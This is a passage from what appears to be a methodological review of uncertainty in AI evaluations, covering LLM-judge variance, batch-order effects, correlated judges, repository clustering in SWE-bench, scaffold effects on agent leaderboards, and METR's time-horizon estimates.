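To see whether published gains exceed measurement error, Anand collected 60 reported improvements whose scores could be converted to a scale from 0 to 5. The median improvement was 0.28 points. For the 17 improvements on MT-Bench, the median was 0.17. Anand estimates that with one judge and MT-Bench's 80 items, the smallest detectable difference is 0.54 points, which is larger than any of those 17 improvements.

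A "detectable" difference here equals 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of that size would be statistically significant only about half the time. To be significant 80 percent of the time, the true difference would have to be 1.4 times as large, or about 0.77 points.

The threshold of 0.54, however, treats the judge as random and uses the general rubric and the nine-judge panel. If a paper claims only that one particular judge gives its system higher marks, we can leave out the model-rater component, and by our arithmetic the threshold falls to about 0.25 points. It is probably lower still when a paper compares a model with a modified version of itself, because a judge's leanings will often affect both. The median MT-Bench improvement is below even 0.25, but some of the 17 may be above it. Many of these papers therefore lack evidence that judges in general would prefer the new system,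 but the improvements may still be real.

The threshold for win rates is about 10 points with one judge and the 500 to 805 items of the standard benchmarks. 37 of the 53 published gains were below this threshold.

Anand also found that intervals from resampling only the items were 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow for claims about judges in general.

### Prompts, judges and runs

Evaluators can vary both the judge and the wording of its instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing compares these sources of variance on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges classified 141 answers as safe or unsafe with five wordings, three temperature settings (which control randomness) and eight runs of each combination, giving 50,760 verdicts. Disagreement among judges accounted for about 44 percent of the variance and wording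 for about 4 percent. Repeating runs brought almost no further gain.

Messing's decomposition omits the interaction between the judge and the model under test. It therefore suits a single score or overall rate better than a comparison of two models, where a judge's favouritism matters most. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work.

The loss of coverage on Chatbot Arena, mentioned earlier, comes from the same study. Three judges each scored 4,676 matches under five wordings, and Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. Naive 95 percent intervals from a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 matches but contained the true value only 78 percent of the time with 2,000. Intervals that accounted for variation across judges and wordings were somewhat too wide for this target because they also allowed for judges and wordings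 that the study didn't include.

Messing also used estimated variance components to decide how to divide a budget of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. This design used as many questions as possible, then divided the remaining calls among different prompt wordings instead of repeating one. It had roughly half the error of standard single-prompt evaluation with the same budget. The single-prompt designs stopped improving once they had used all 200 available questions. The result supports varying prompts, but it is not evidence about judges, because a program can mark multiple-choice answers.

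### Rating several items in one batch

Evaluators often save money by putting many items into one request and asking the judge to rate them in turn. The ratings are then no longer independent. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three judges accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0 percent of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6 percent of those that followed an acceptance.

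Part of that gap could arise even if earlier ratings had no influence. Each proposal appears once per batch, so after a weak proposal the remaining ones are slightly better on average. This could explain up to 1/29, or 3.4 points, of the 6.4-point gap. Li and Ding's mixed model removes this effect by estimating each proposal's quality:

log-odds of acceptance = quality of the item + β × previous rating + γ × first in batch + batch effect

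The previous rating is coded as 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. For Gemini, β was −0.53, so an acceptance would lower the next proposal's chance of acceptance from 50 to about 37 percent. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, ratings further back also mattered.

Severity also varied from batch to batch, with a standard deviation of 0.67 for Gemini and 1.08 for GPT-5.4-mini. If GPT-5.4-mini accepts a proposal half the time in an average batch, it accepts it about a quarter of the time in a batch one standard deviation stricter. These batch effects cancel when every batch contains all the items being compared. But if each model's answers are in a separate batch, the batch effect is confounded with the difference between the models.

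Position within the batch can matter even more. Li and Ding simulated six equally good items using values fitted to Claude Haiku 4.5. The first item was accepted 91 percent of the time, the second 42 percent, and the others close to 50 percent.

If the order is random, averaging over many batches still identifies the best item, provided it is far enough ahead of the second best. Comparing groups of items is harder, because groups with the same average quality in log-odds can have different acceptance rates. Suppose every item in one group has log-odds of −0.5, while half the items in a second group are at −1.77 and half at 0.77. Both groups average −0.5, but the judge accepts 38 percent of the first and 41 percent of the second. In a simulation with a similar difference in spread, a test on average ratings found a difference between the groups 18 percent of the time with 30 batches and 55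 percent with 150. The mixed model's standard test found one about 5 percent of the time.

Li and Ding call these results false positives, which is right if the estimand is average log-odds. But if an evaluator wants to know which group the judge accepts more often, the difference between 41 and 38 percent is real. The evaluator therefore needs to choose a scale before deciding whether a plain average is biased.

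In a real example, Li and Ding asked the judges whether the links two methods found between statistical terms were meaningful. Human evaluators had preferred one of the methods, GNC-lasso, in a 2020 paper on which Li was the lead author.

| Judge | Average ratings | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Favours GNC-lasso | Favours GNC-lasso |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Inconclusive | Favours GNC-lasso |
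| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Favours the rival | Inconclusive |

The mixed model agreed better with the human evaluation. But the p-values, some below one in a trillion, were computed by resampling batches with the links held fixed. Each method contributed only 15 distinct links, so the evidence about the methods in general is much weaker than these p-values suggest.

### Balanced orders

A *Williams design* replaces random orders with a set of orders in which each item appears in every position equally often and directly follows every other item equally often. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB form a Williams design for four items. When the number of items is even, a Williams design needs only as many orders as there are items.

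Li and Ding simulated choosing the best of six items from average ratings. With the values fitted to Claude Haiku 4.5, the Williams design found the best item 1.2, 2.0 and 3.1 percentage points more often than random orders, using 6, 12 and 18 batches respectively. With the values for Gemini, whose ratings hardly depended on position, the design did no better than random orders.

The design is worth using for small sets because it costs nothing extra. It matters less for larger sets because most of the imbalance comes from the first position. It did not help the mixed model, which already adjusts for position. Rating each item in a separate request avoids dependence between ratings altogether, but the evaluator pays to repeat the instructions for each item.

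### Judges from the same family

The formulas for adding judges assume that each new judge is drawn independently from a population. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so their biases are likely to be related. Judges are nested in families much as tasks are nested in repositories, so a panel of four judges from one family is a sample of only one family.

Anand compared five open-weight judges on identical material. After adjustment for scale use, judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. This ratio is based on few pairs, since one of the five was the only member of its family. A copy of a judge accessed through another provider disagreed with the original only 1.4 to 5.0 percent as much as distinct current models disagreed with each other, so it hardly counted as a separate judge.

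Mixing model families helps less than the ratio of 2.17 suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. The correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family, barely higher than for pairs from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between two models from different families, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

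Anand measured disagreement in scores for open-ended answers, while Kohli measured errors on a classification task where human annotators often disagreed. Both advise against counting each judge as an independent opinion, and Anand found that mixing model families did not reduce the number of judges needed. A panel from several families is still better for claims about judges in general, because a panel from one developer can't show how much families differ.

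### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

If every judge favours long answers, a model that writes long answers scores well with all of them, and a generalizability analysis then includes the shared preference in the real difference between models. When Kishore built this preference into simulated ratings, the variance counted as signal rose, and the ratings still passed every conventional check of agreement with human raters. Only a separate regression on length revealed the preference. In Anand's real data, length accounted for 13 to 17 percent of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks, although longer answers may sometimes be better.

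Judges can also all agree on a wrong answer. Kohli's nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer differed from the human majority's on 9.1 percent of those items. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

Anand reports a similar gap on SummEval, a set of article summaries with human ratings. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with the consensus of three human experts only from 0.60 to 0.71. The model-rater component was 0.07 to 0.13 times the variance between systems for LLM judges and 0.34 times for the experts. Anand takes this as evidence that human raters would make the benchmark less precise, but LLM judges would also agree more closely if they shared the same errors.

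In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, 16 models rated transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. Their ratings were more closely related to one another than to those of trained human raters. The human raters had watched videos of the lessons, so information missing from the transcripts may explain part of the gap. Combining the models made their ratings even less consistent with how much the pupils learned, and missing information is a less convincing explanation for that.

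On Chatbot Arena, Messing found that scores averaged over judges and wordings agreed with the human voter in 72.5 percent of matches, compared with 67.0 percent for a single judge. Averaging can remove errors that judges don't share, but measuring the errors they do share requires comparison with human labels.

How closely a judge appears to agree with people depends on the measure used. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that a judge that agreed with people about 85 percent of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Ties, which the 85 percent figure excludes, probably explain some of the difference. If there were no ties and the two answers were equally likely to win, 85 percent agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.70.

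## Tasks, repositories and scaffolds in coding and agent benchmarks

Coding benchmarks that score patches by running tests have no rater terms in their error bars, but they still have two facets with very few levels. The tasks come from a small number of repositories, and most models run in only one or two scaffolds, often called harnesses.

### The repositories in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 issues very unevenly from 12 open-source Python projects. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 231 from Django, 75 from SymPy, 44 from Sphinx, 34 from Matplotlib, 32 from scikit-learn, 22 each from Astropy and xarray, 19 from pytest, 10 from Pylint, 8 from Requests, 2 from seaborn and 1 from Flask.

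The squares of these counts add up to 64,600, so a randomly chosen issue comes from a repository with 64,600/500 = 129 issues on average. If the twelve repositories were equal in size, each would have 42. If differences between repositories dominate the error, the benchmark gives only as much precision as 500²/64,600 = 3.9 repositories of equal size.

The design effect is therefore about 1 + 128 × ICC. For an agent that passes 75 percent of the issues, the naive standard error is 1.9 points. The table gives the corrected values for three correlations.

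| ICC within repositories | Design effect | SE (points) | Equivalent number of independent issues | SE if the 12 repositories were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 219 | 2.3 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 67 | 3.4 |
| 0.10 | 13.8 | 7.2 | 36 | 4.4 |

Correlations of this size are realistic. A system in *RepoGraph* (2024) resolved 34 percent of Django issues, 21 percent of SymPy issues and 13 of 16 Sphinx issues, though the system is old and the Sphinx sample is small. Weak tests also cluster by repository. Yu and colleagues wrote stricter tests for about half of the issues, and from their counts we estimate an ICC of roughly 0.08 for whether an issue's tests needed strengthening.

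Giving every repository equal weight would not help, because Flask's single issue would then count as much as all of Django's issues combined. With an ICC of 0.05, a mixed model's intermediate weights would reduce the standard error from 5.3 to about 3.9 points, but they would also change the estimand.

The larger figures apply to any claim that extends beyond these 12 projects, but even they don't account for the bias that results if models saw the projects' code in training. They probably did, because the projects are famous. An earlier study, cited in an audit of the leaderboard discussed below, gave models only the text of an issue. The models named the faulty file 76 percent of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53 percent of the time on unfamiliar repositories.

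Newer benchmarks spread their tasks across more repositories. SWE-bench's multilingual version has 300 tasks from 42 repositories, and *SWE-Bench++* (2025) has 11,133 tasks from 3,971. If the repositories were equal in size, an ICC of 0.05 would give design effects of only 1.3 and 1.1.

Results from repeated attempts at one task are much more strongly correlated than results from different tasks in one repository. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) reports an ICC of at least 0.71 among attempts at the same issue in all four of its data sets. At an ICC of 0.71, five attempts at one issue give about as much information as 1.3 independent issues. Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five attempts per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). Those attempts are useful for measuring run-to-run variation and for comparing two agents on the same tasks, but they are a poor substitute for more tasks when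 estimating one agent's score.

### A harness comparison by task and by repository

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) analysed one comparison twice, first with tasks as the unit and then with repositories. In the control condition, Lewis's harness showed the model its full history and stopped when the context window was full. In the treatment condition, it shortened old tool output as the window filled and intervened when the model got stuck in a loop. The main test on SWE-bench Verified used the open-weight model Qwen3.6, a small window of 20,480 tokens and 169 tasks. The model solved 43 tasks in the control condition and 72 in the treatment condition, a difference of 17.2 percentage points.

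| | Tasks as units | Repositories as units |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 169 | 11 |
| Treatment better, control better, tied | 34, 5, 130 | 6, 0, 5 |
| 95% interval for the difference, points | 10.7 to 23.7 | 9.6 to 20.1 |
| p-value | below 0.0001 | 0.031 |
| p-value adjusted for six repository-level tests | not applicable | 0.0625 |

The adjusted p-value of 0.0625 is above the usual threshold because few repositories were informative, not because the results were inconsistent. No repository favoured the control. The test counts only the direction of the difference in each repository, so with six repositories the unadjusted p-value cannot be below 0.031, and the correction for multiple tests doubles it.

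The repository interval is slightly narrower than the task interval, but clustering has not made the estimate more precise. An ordinary bootstrap tends to understate uncertainty when there are only 11 clusters of unequal size. Each repository, including Django, is missing from about 35 percent of the resamples. The repository interval extends 7.6 points below the estimate and 2.9 above it, which suggests that one or two large repositories account for much of the gain.

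Results on the other benchmarks depended on how many repositories showed an effect in the same direction. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to Verified, the treatment did better in all 11 repositories, with an adjusted p-value of 0.006. On FeatureBench with a very large window, the treatment increased the average share of target tests passed from 23.9 to 30.7 percent. The p-value for this increase was 0.0002 when analyzed by task but 0.096 when analyzed by repository.

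With Qwen3.6 and a small window, the evidence for the treatment is strong on these tasks and fairly good for similar repositories. Lewis found no benefit with a window of 262,144 tokens, where the model solved 102 of the same 169 Verified tasks under control and 101 under treatment. Each task had only one run per condition, so the intervals do not separate random variation between runs from lasting differences between tasks.

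### The top of the leaderboard

Differences between the best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard are much smaller than 17 points. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 134 submissions as of July 2026, all dating from 2023 to 2025. The top two each resolved 396 of the 500 issues. All of the top ten resolved the same 285 issues and failed the same 51, so only the remaining 164 distinguished any of the ten from one another.

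Liu and colleagues then compared neighbouring entries in the top thirty with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one system solved and the other failed. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly at the 5 percent level, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. A typical pair differed on 61 tasks, but these split so evenly that the median gap in score was one task. When two systems differ on 61 tasks, one must lead by about 15 tasks (1.96 × √61), or 3.1 points, for the gap to be significant.

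Dropping the issues that all systems solve or none solve would not help separate systems with neighbouring ranks. When Liu and colleagues did this, the spread of scores in the top thirty grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the paired test still separated no neighbours, because those issues had no effect on it in the first place. Adding more issues like those already in the benchmark would help only slowly, since separating a typical pair of leading systems would take about 26,000 such issues if the observed pattern of disagreement continued.

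All of these tests treat the 500 issues as independent. Suppose we want to know which of two agents is better on other repositories, and the paired differences have an ICC of only 0.01 within repositories. The lead needed then rises from 3.1 to about 4.6 points. An ICC of 0.05 raises it to 8.3 points, nearly the full spread of the top thirty. Even these figures are too small, because the multiplier they use, 1.96, assumes many clusters.

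Accounting for repository clustering would therefore be unlikely to make any neighbours separable, and it would weaken some of the distinctions that Liu and colleagues found. Of the 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 were separable before correction for multiple tests and 41 afterwards. On the full SWE-bench test set, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs were separable, partly because it has 2,294 issues, but those issues come from the same 12 repositories. Even if the repositories were equal in size, an ICC of 0.01 would make the standard errors 1.7 times as large.

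Accounting for clustering can overturn conclusions about code in use as well as about benchmark scores. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compared how long code written by the agent Devin and code written by humans lasted after being merged. Either 15 or 3 of the analyses indicated that Devin's code was replaced sooner, depending on which of three standard errors the researchers used. Comparisons within repositories detected no difference.

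### Scaffolds as a facet

Leaderboard scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model. In Liu and colleagues' data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved between 168 and 317 issues across nine scaffolds, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Among models with at least two scaffolds, the median range was 15.6 points. Some of this variation has other causes, since teams chose their own scaffolds and put in different amounts of work. Repeat submissions of the same scaffold and model also differed by a median of 5.4 points.

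*Continue or Restart?* made a more controlled comparison of two popular scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, using the same Qwen3.5 model on 7,102 shared tasks. The model solved 47.3 percent of the tasks with SWE-agent and 33.2 percent with OpenHands. Resampling whole repositories gave a 95 percent interval of 12.3 to 16.0 points for the gap.

Running every model with the same scaffold does not guarantee a fair ranking, because a scaffold's effect depends on the model. Liu and colleagues found that the scaffold Agentless did better than EPAM's scaffold with one model and worse with another. With Lewis's treatment, the model Devstral solved 31 more of the 169 tasks, while Nemotron solved only 9 more.

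Scaffolds also change which tasks a model solves. With GPT-5.5 on all 500 Verified issues, Lewis's control harness and the widely used mini-SWE-agent produced different outcomes on 62 issues (12.4 percent). Neighbouring leaderboard entries differ on about the same number of issues, but here both harnesses ran the same model. Rerunning a single harness would also produce some differences, but Lewis did not measure how many.

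The default view of the Verified leaderboard now shows every model running in mini-SWE-agent. This makes the comparison fairer, because no model benefits from a more elaborate scaffold. But a model that suits mini-SWE-agent still has an advantage, and adding more issues will not average it out. Updating a scaffold can also change scores. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own version of the benchmark, re-evaluated key models after a major upgrade to its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, and their scores improved significantly.

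### Ranking systems and ranking models

Michael Hardy and colleagues measured these effects for *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, using 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection maintained at Princeton. The runs cover nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. For each benchmark, they fitted a Bayesian logistic model with terms for tasks, models, scaffolds and every pairing of the three. They then calculated two generalizability coefficients from the same variance components. For ranking models, the coefficient is

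σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mi)/nᵢ + σ²(ms)/nₛ + σ²(e)/nᵢnₛ]

where s stands for scaffold and i for task. For ranking systems, the signal is S = σ²(m) + σ²(s) + σ²(ms), and the coefficient is

S / [S + (σ²(mi) + σ²(si) + σ²(e))/nᵢ]

Here σ²(ms) is the variance due to the match between model and scaffold, which counts as signal only in the system ranking, and σ²(s) is the variance due to general differences between scaffolds.

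| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Scaffolds | Systems run | System reliability | Model reliability | Model reliability, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 34 | 3 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 17 | 3 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 19 | 2 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 23 | 3 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
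| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 24 | 2 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 13 | 2 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 21 | 2 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18 | 2 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 13 | 2 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Unlimited tasks would raise model reliability by at most 0.097, the gain on τ-bench Airline, because adding tasks does not reduce the model-by-scaffold variance term, σ²(ms)/nₛ. The published components reproduce the table only if nₛ, the number of scaffolds, is 1, so the model reliabilities describe rankings made with a single scaffold. Adding scaffolds could raise reliability considerably. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset, we calculate from the average estimates that a second scaffold would raise model reliability from 0.52 to 0.68, whereas unlimited tasks would leave it at 0.52.

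Liu and colleagues could not separate any neighbouring systems, although their benchmark had ten times as many tasks as the one that gave a system reliability of 0.993. The results differ mostly because the two studies compared different sets of systems. When Liu and colleagues calculated KR-20, a similar coefficient, they got 0.994 for all 134 submissions, 0.722 for the top twenty and 0.475 for the top ten.

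### Two or three scaffolds per benchmark

The model reliabilities depend on separating a model's general strength from how well it works with a particular scaffold. This requires running the same model with several scaffolds, which few evaluators had done. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, 24 models formed only 26 systems, so two models ran with both scaffolds. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, only one model did.

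For a model that ran with only one scaffold, the data can determine only the sum of the model's strength and its match with that scaffold. Hardy and colleagues gave both components the same prior, which would tend to divide that sum about evenly and produce a reliability near one half, whatever the true split. The reliability of 0.543 for SWE-bench Verified Mini may therefore reflect the prior more than the models.

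The alternative estimates support this suspicion. In a standard logistic mixed model fitted to the same data, models account for 27.2 percent of the variance and model-scaffold matches for 4.2 percent, which implies a ceiling of 0.87 instead of 0.55. For USACO, models account for none of the variance. On GAIA, where 13 models ran with both scaffolds, the two methods imply similar ceilings of 0.33 and 0.35. GAIA's low reliability is therefore better supported than the figure for SWE-bench Verified Mini.

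The general differences between scaffolds are even less certain, because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, estimates of the scaffold's share of variation range from 7 to 65 percent across five estimation methods. Hardy and colleagues also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two randomly chosen scaffolds would rank the same models. The estimate for Online-Mind2Web was 0.15, with a 95 percent interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The estimate for CORE-Bench Hard was precise enough to support a conclusion, at 0.85 with an interval from 0.63 to 0.95.

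The scaffolds were not a random sample either. A benchmark typically has one general-purpose scaffold and one built for that benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Model rankings might be more similar between two general-purpose scaffolds than between the two types.

The analysis has no term for repositories. At least 20 of the 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified Mini are from Django, according to the list in *SWE-Replay* (2026). "Unlimited tasks" therefore means unlimited tasks from the same few projects. If some models or systems are better suited to Django than others, both coefficients are too high for a claim about other repositories.

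### Pooling benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues also fitted one statistical model to all nine benchmarks to estimate how reliably the scores would rank models across agent tasks in general. The projected reliability is about 0.44 when all the tasks come from one benchmark, and rises to 0.75 when the same number of tasks is spread over nine.

We can roughly reproduce this from their estimates. On the log-odds scale, the variance is 0.61 between models, 0.27 for the model-benchmark interaction, 0.13 for the model-scaffold interaction, and 0.30 for the three-way interaction. With one scaffold and 450 tasks from one benchmark, the interactions and a small task term give an error variance of 0.71 and a reliability of 0.46. Using 50 tasks from each of nine benchmarks divides the two interactions that involve benchmarks by nine, which lowers the error variance to 0.20 and raises the reliability to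 0.75.

The direction of this result holds if the matches between models and benchmarks vary at all, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the standard deviation of the model-scaffold component runs from 0.05 to 0.61. If we hold the other components fixed, this range gives a reliability between 0.58 and 0.89 with nine benchmarks. The projection also depends on one strong benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, whose removal lowered the estimated reliability more than removing any other.

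Pooling scores across benchmarks is wrong for a company that wants an agent only for coding, because scores on web browsing or airline bookings would obscure a model's particular strength at coding. If we count models' strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks as signal rather than error in the calculation above, the reliability of a single typical benchmark rises from 0.46 to 0.67, and almost all the remaining error comes from scaffolds.

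Hardy and colleagues checked their pooled model estimates against four other agent benchmarks. The estimates had a mean rank correlation of 0.79 with the outside rankings, compared with 0.46 for simple average scores. But each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and all four intervals for the improvement included zero.

### SWE-bench Verified today

SWE-bench Verified no longer measures progress at the frontier well, and not only because of sampling error. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labelled the benchmark "Flawed" as of November 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says the benchmark stopped giving meaningful signal about software development because of design faults and contamination.

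The tasks are also easy by current standards. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that human annotators expected about 90 percent of them to take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Brand and Denain also estimate that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks are faulty, which is larger than the score gap between most of the leading entries.

Changing the tests can change the ranking even when every agent's patches stay the same. The top thirty agents produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and Yu and colleagues' stricter tests rejected 2,184 of them. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it from first place to fifth. Language models wrote the new tests, so some rejections may be mistaken, but METR's maintainers also rejected many passing patches.

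OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks, estimated that about 30 percent were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Broken tasks bias scores, and clustering standard errors by repository does not account for that bias. The bias can also differ between models, because code that happens to meet an unstated requirement can pass where code that meets only the stated requirements fails.

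SWE-bench Verified can still reveal large differences, such as those between weak and strong agents or good and bad scaffolds, but a lead of one or two points at the top of its leaderboard is too small to support a choice between agents. Its results are unusually easy to reanalyse because its maintainers publish the outcome of every task for each submission.

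## Trend estimates from task time horizons

Pass rates are a poor guide to how fast models are improving once most models solve most of a benchmark's tasks. METR instead reports each model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Horizons have grown from a few seconds to many hours, so one trend can cover several generations of models. They are estimated from nested data, in which each attempt belongs to a task and each task belongs to a family of similar tasks.

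### From pass rates to a horizon

Alexander Barry set out the calculation in a March 2026 research note for METR. The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, with 1 to 20 tasks in each family. A model usually attempts every task eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results separately:

log-odds of success = β × [ln(h) − ln(t)]

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the model succeeds half the time. On the same curve, the 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

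For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the horizon was about 12 hours and the 80 percent horizon about 70 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.6, so doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Because this curve is so shallow, small changes in pass rates change the estimated horizon substantially. If Opus 4.6 had passed 5 percentage points more of the tasks near its horizon, and done similarly better on the others, the estimate would have been about 40 percent longer.

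Each task is weighted by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this as a compromise between two estimands, performance on a randomly chosen task and performance on a task from a randomly chosen family. Barry found that removing the weights changed horizons by less than 10 percent.

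### Families, tasks and attempts

METR gets its intervals from a hierarchical bootstrap over families, tasks and attempts, refitting the curve in each repetition.

| Layer | What redrawing it captures |
|---|---|
| Families | The suite may contain more of the kinds of work that suit a model |
| Tasks | A family may contain unusually easy or hard examples |
| Attempts | A model may be lucky or unlucky in particular runs |

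The attempts layer adds little uncertainty because repeated attempts usually have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian found that all attempts agreed for 83 percent of the combinations of model and task, compared with about 60 percent expected if attempts were independent. Redrawing attempts changes nothing when they all agree. Most results are consistent even on tasks near a model's horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

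A hierarchical bootstrap can count some variation twice, as explained earlier. Here, resampling attempts adds little excess variance, and resampling tasks adds none in families with only one task.

### Longer tasks and narrower intervals

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The table gives horizons in minutes with 95 percent intervals, and we added the ratio of the upper to the lower bound.

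| Model | Version 1.0 | Ratio | Version 1.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 11.5 | 320 (170 to 729) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 4.1 | 214 (117 to 480) | 4.1 |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 3.4 | 121 (74 to 201) | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 3.4 | 60 (32 to 106) | 3.3 |

Adding a third more tasks would normally narrow an interval by about 14 percent. The interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed by 40 percent on a log scale, probably because the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of about an hour, so the added long tasks barely affected its interval.

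The intervals later widened. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, with an upper bound again more than 12 times the lower. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes this to the shortage of very long tasks and the near-saturation of the suite. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the data place almost no limit on how far its curve extends.

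### Curves and public tasks

The bootstrap repeats METR's analysis on different tasks, so it can't show how a different analysis would change the results. Barry tried several alternative analyses and reported most of the results for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the upper limit of the task suite.

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. To show this, Barry changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This only improved the record, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. METR also flattened its curves by mistake until March 2026 by penalizing steep slopes. Correcting this lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

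Other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. When Barry tested predictions on task families left out of the fit, a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model did best.

About 15 percent of the tasks are public, so models might have seen them in training. Excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, but changes most other models' horizons by only 5 to 10 percent. The drop comes almost entirely from a few research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate. A few tasks can therefore change a horizon estimate a lot, and the bootstrap does account for this kind of chance variation.

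### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's human time as exact. For most tasks, this time is the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has no valid measurements for 29 percent of tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, since only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more have measured human times.

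Barry estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80 percent of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The bootstrap redraws tasks with their recorded lengths, so it captures some of the scatter from these errors but can't detect bias. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, since an upward error helps place a task among the longest. A model that passes these tasks gets too long a horizon.

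To estimate the bias, Barry used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds more noise to the recorded lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. This lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36 percent, but the extrapolation is very uncertain, and Barry can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60 percent. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15 percent.

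| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | Horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard analysis | 12 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Corrected for noise, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min |

The last figure is at the bottom of the published interval. Barry says that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate inside the interval, but two of them together can lower it all the way to the bottom. An error bar for Opus 4.6 that covered both these choices and the sampling of tasks would extend well below five hours.

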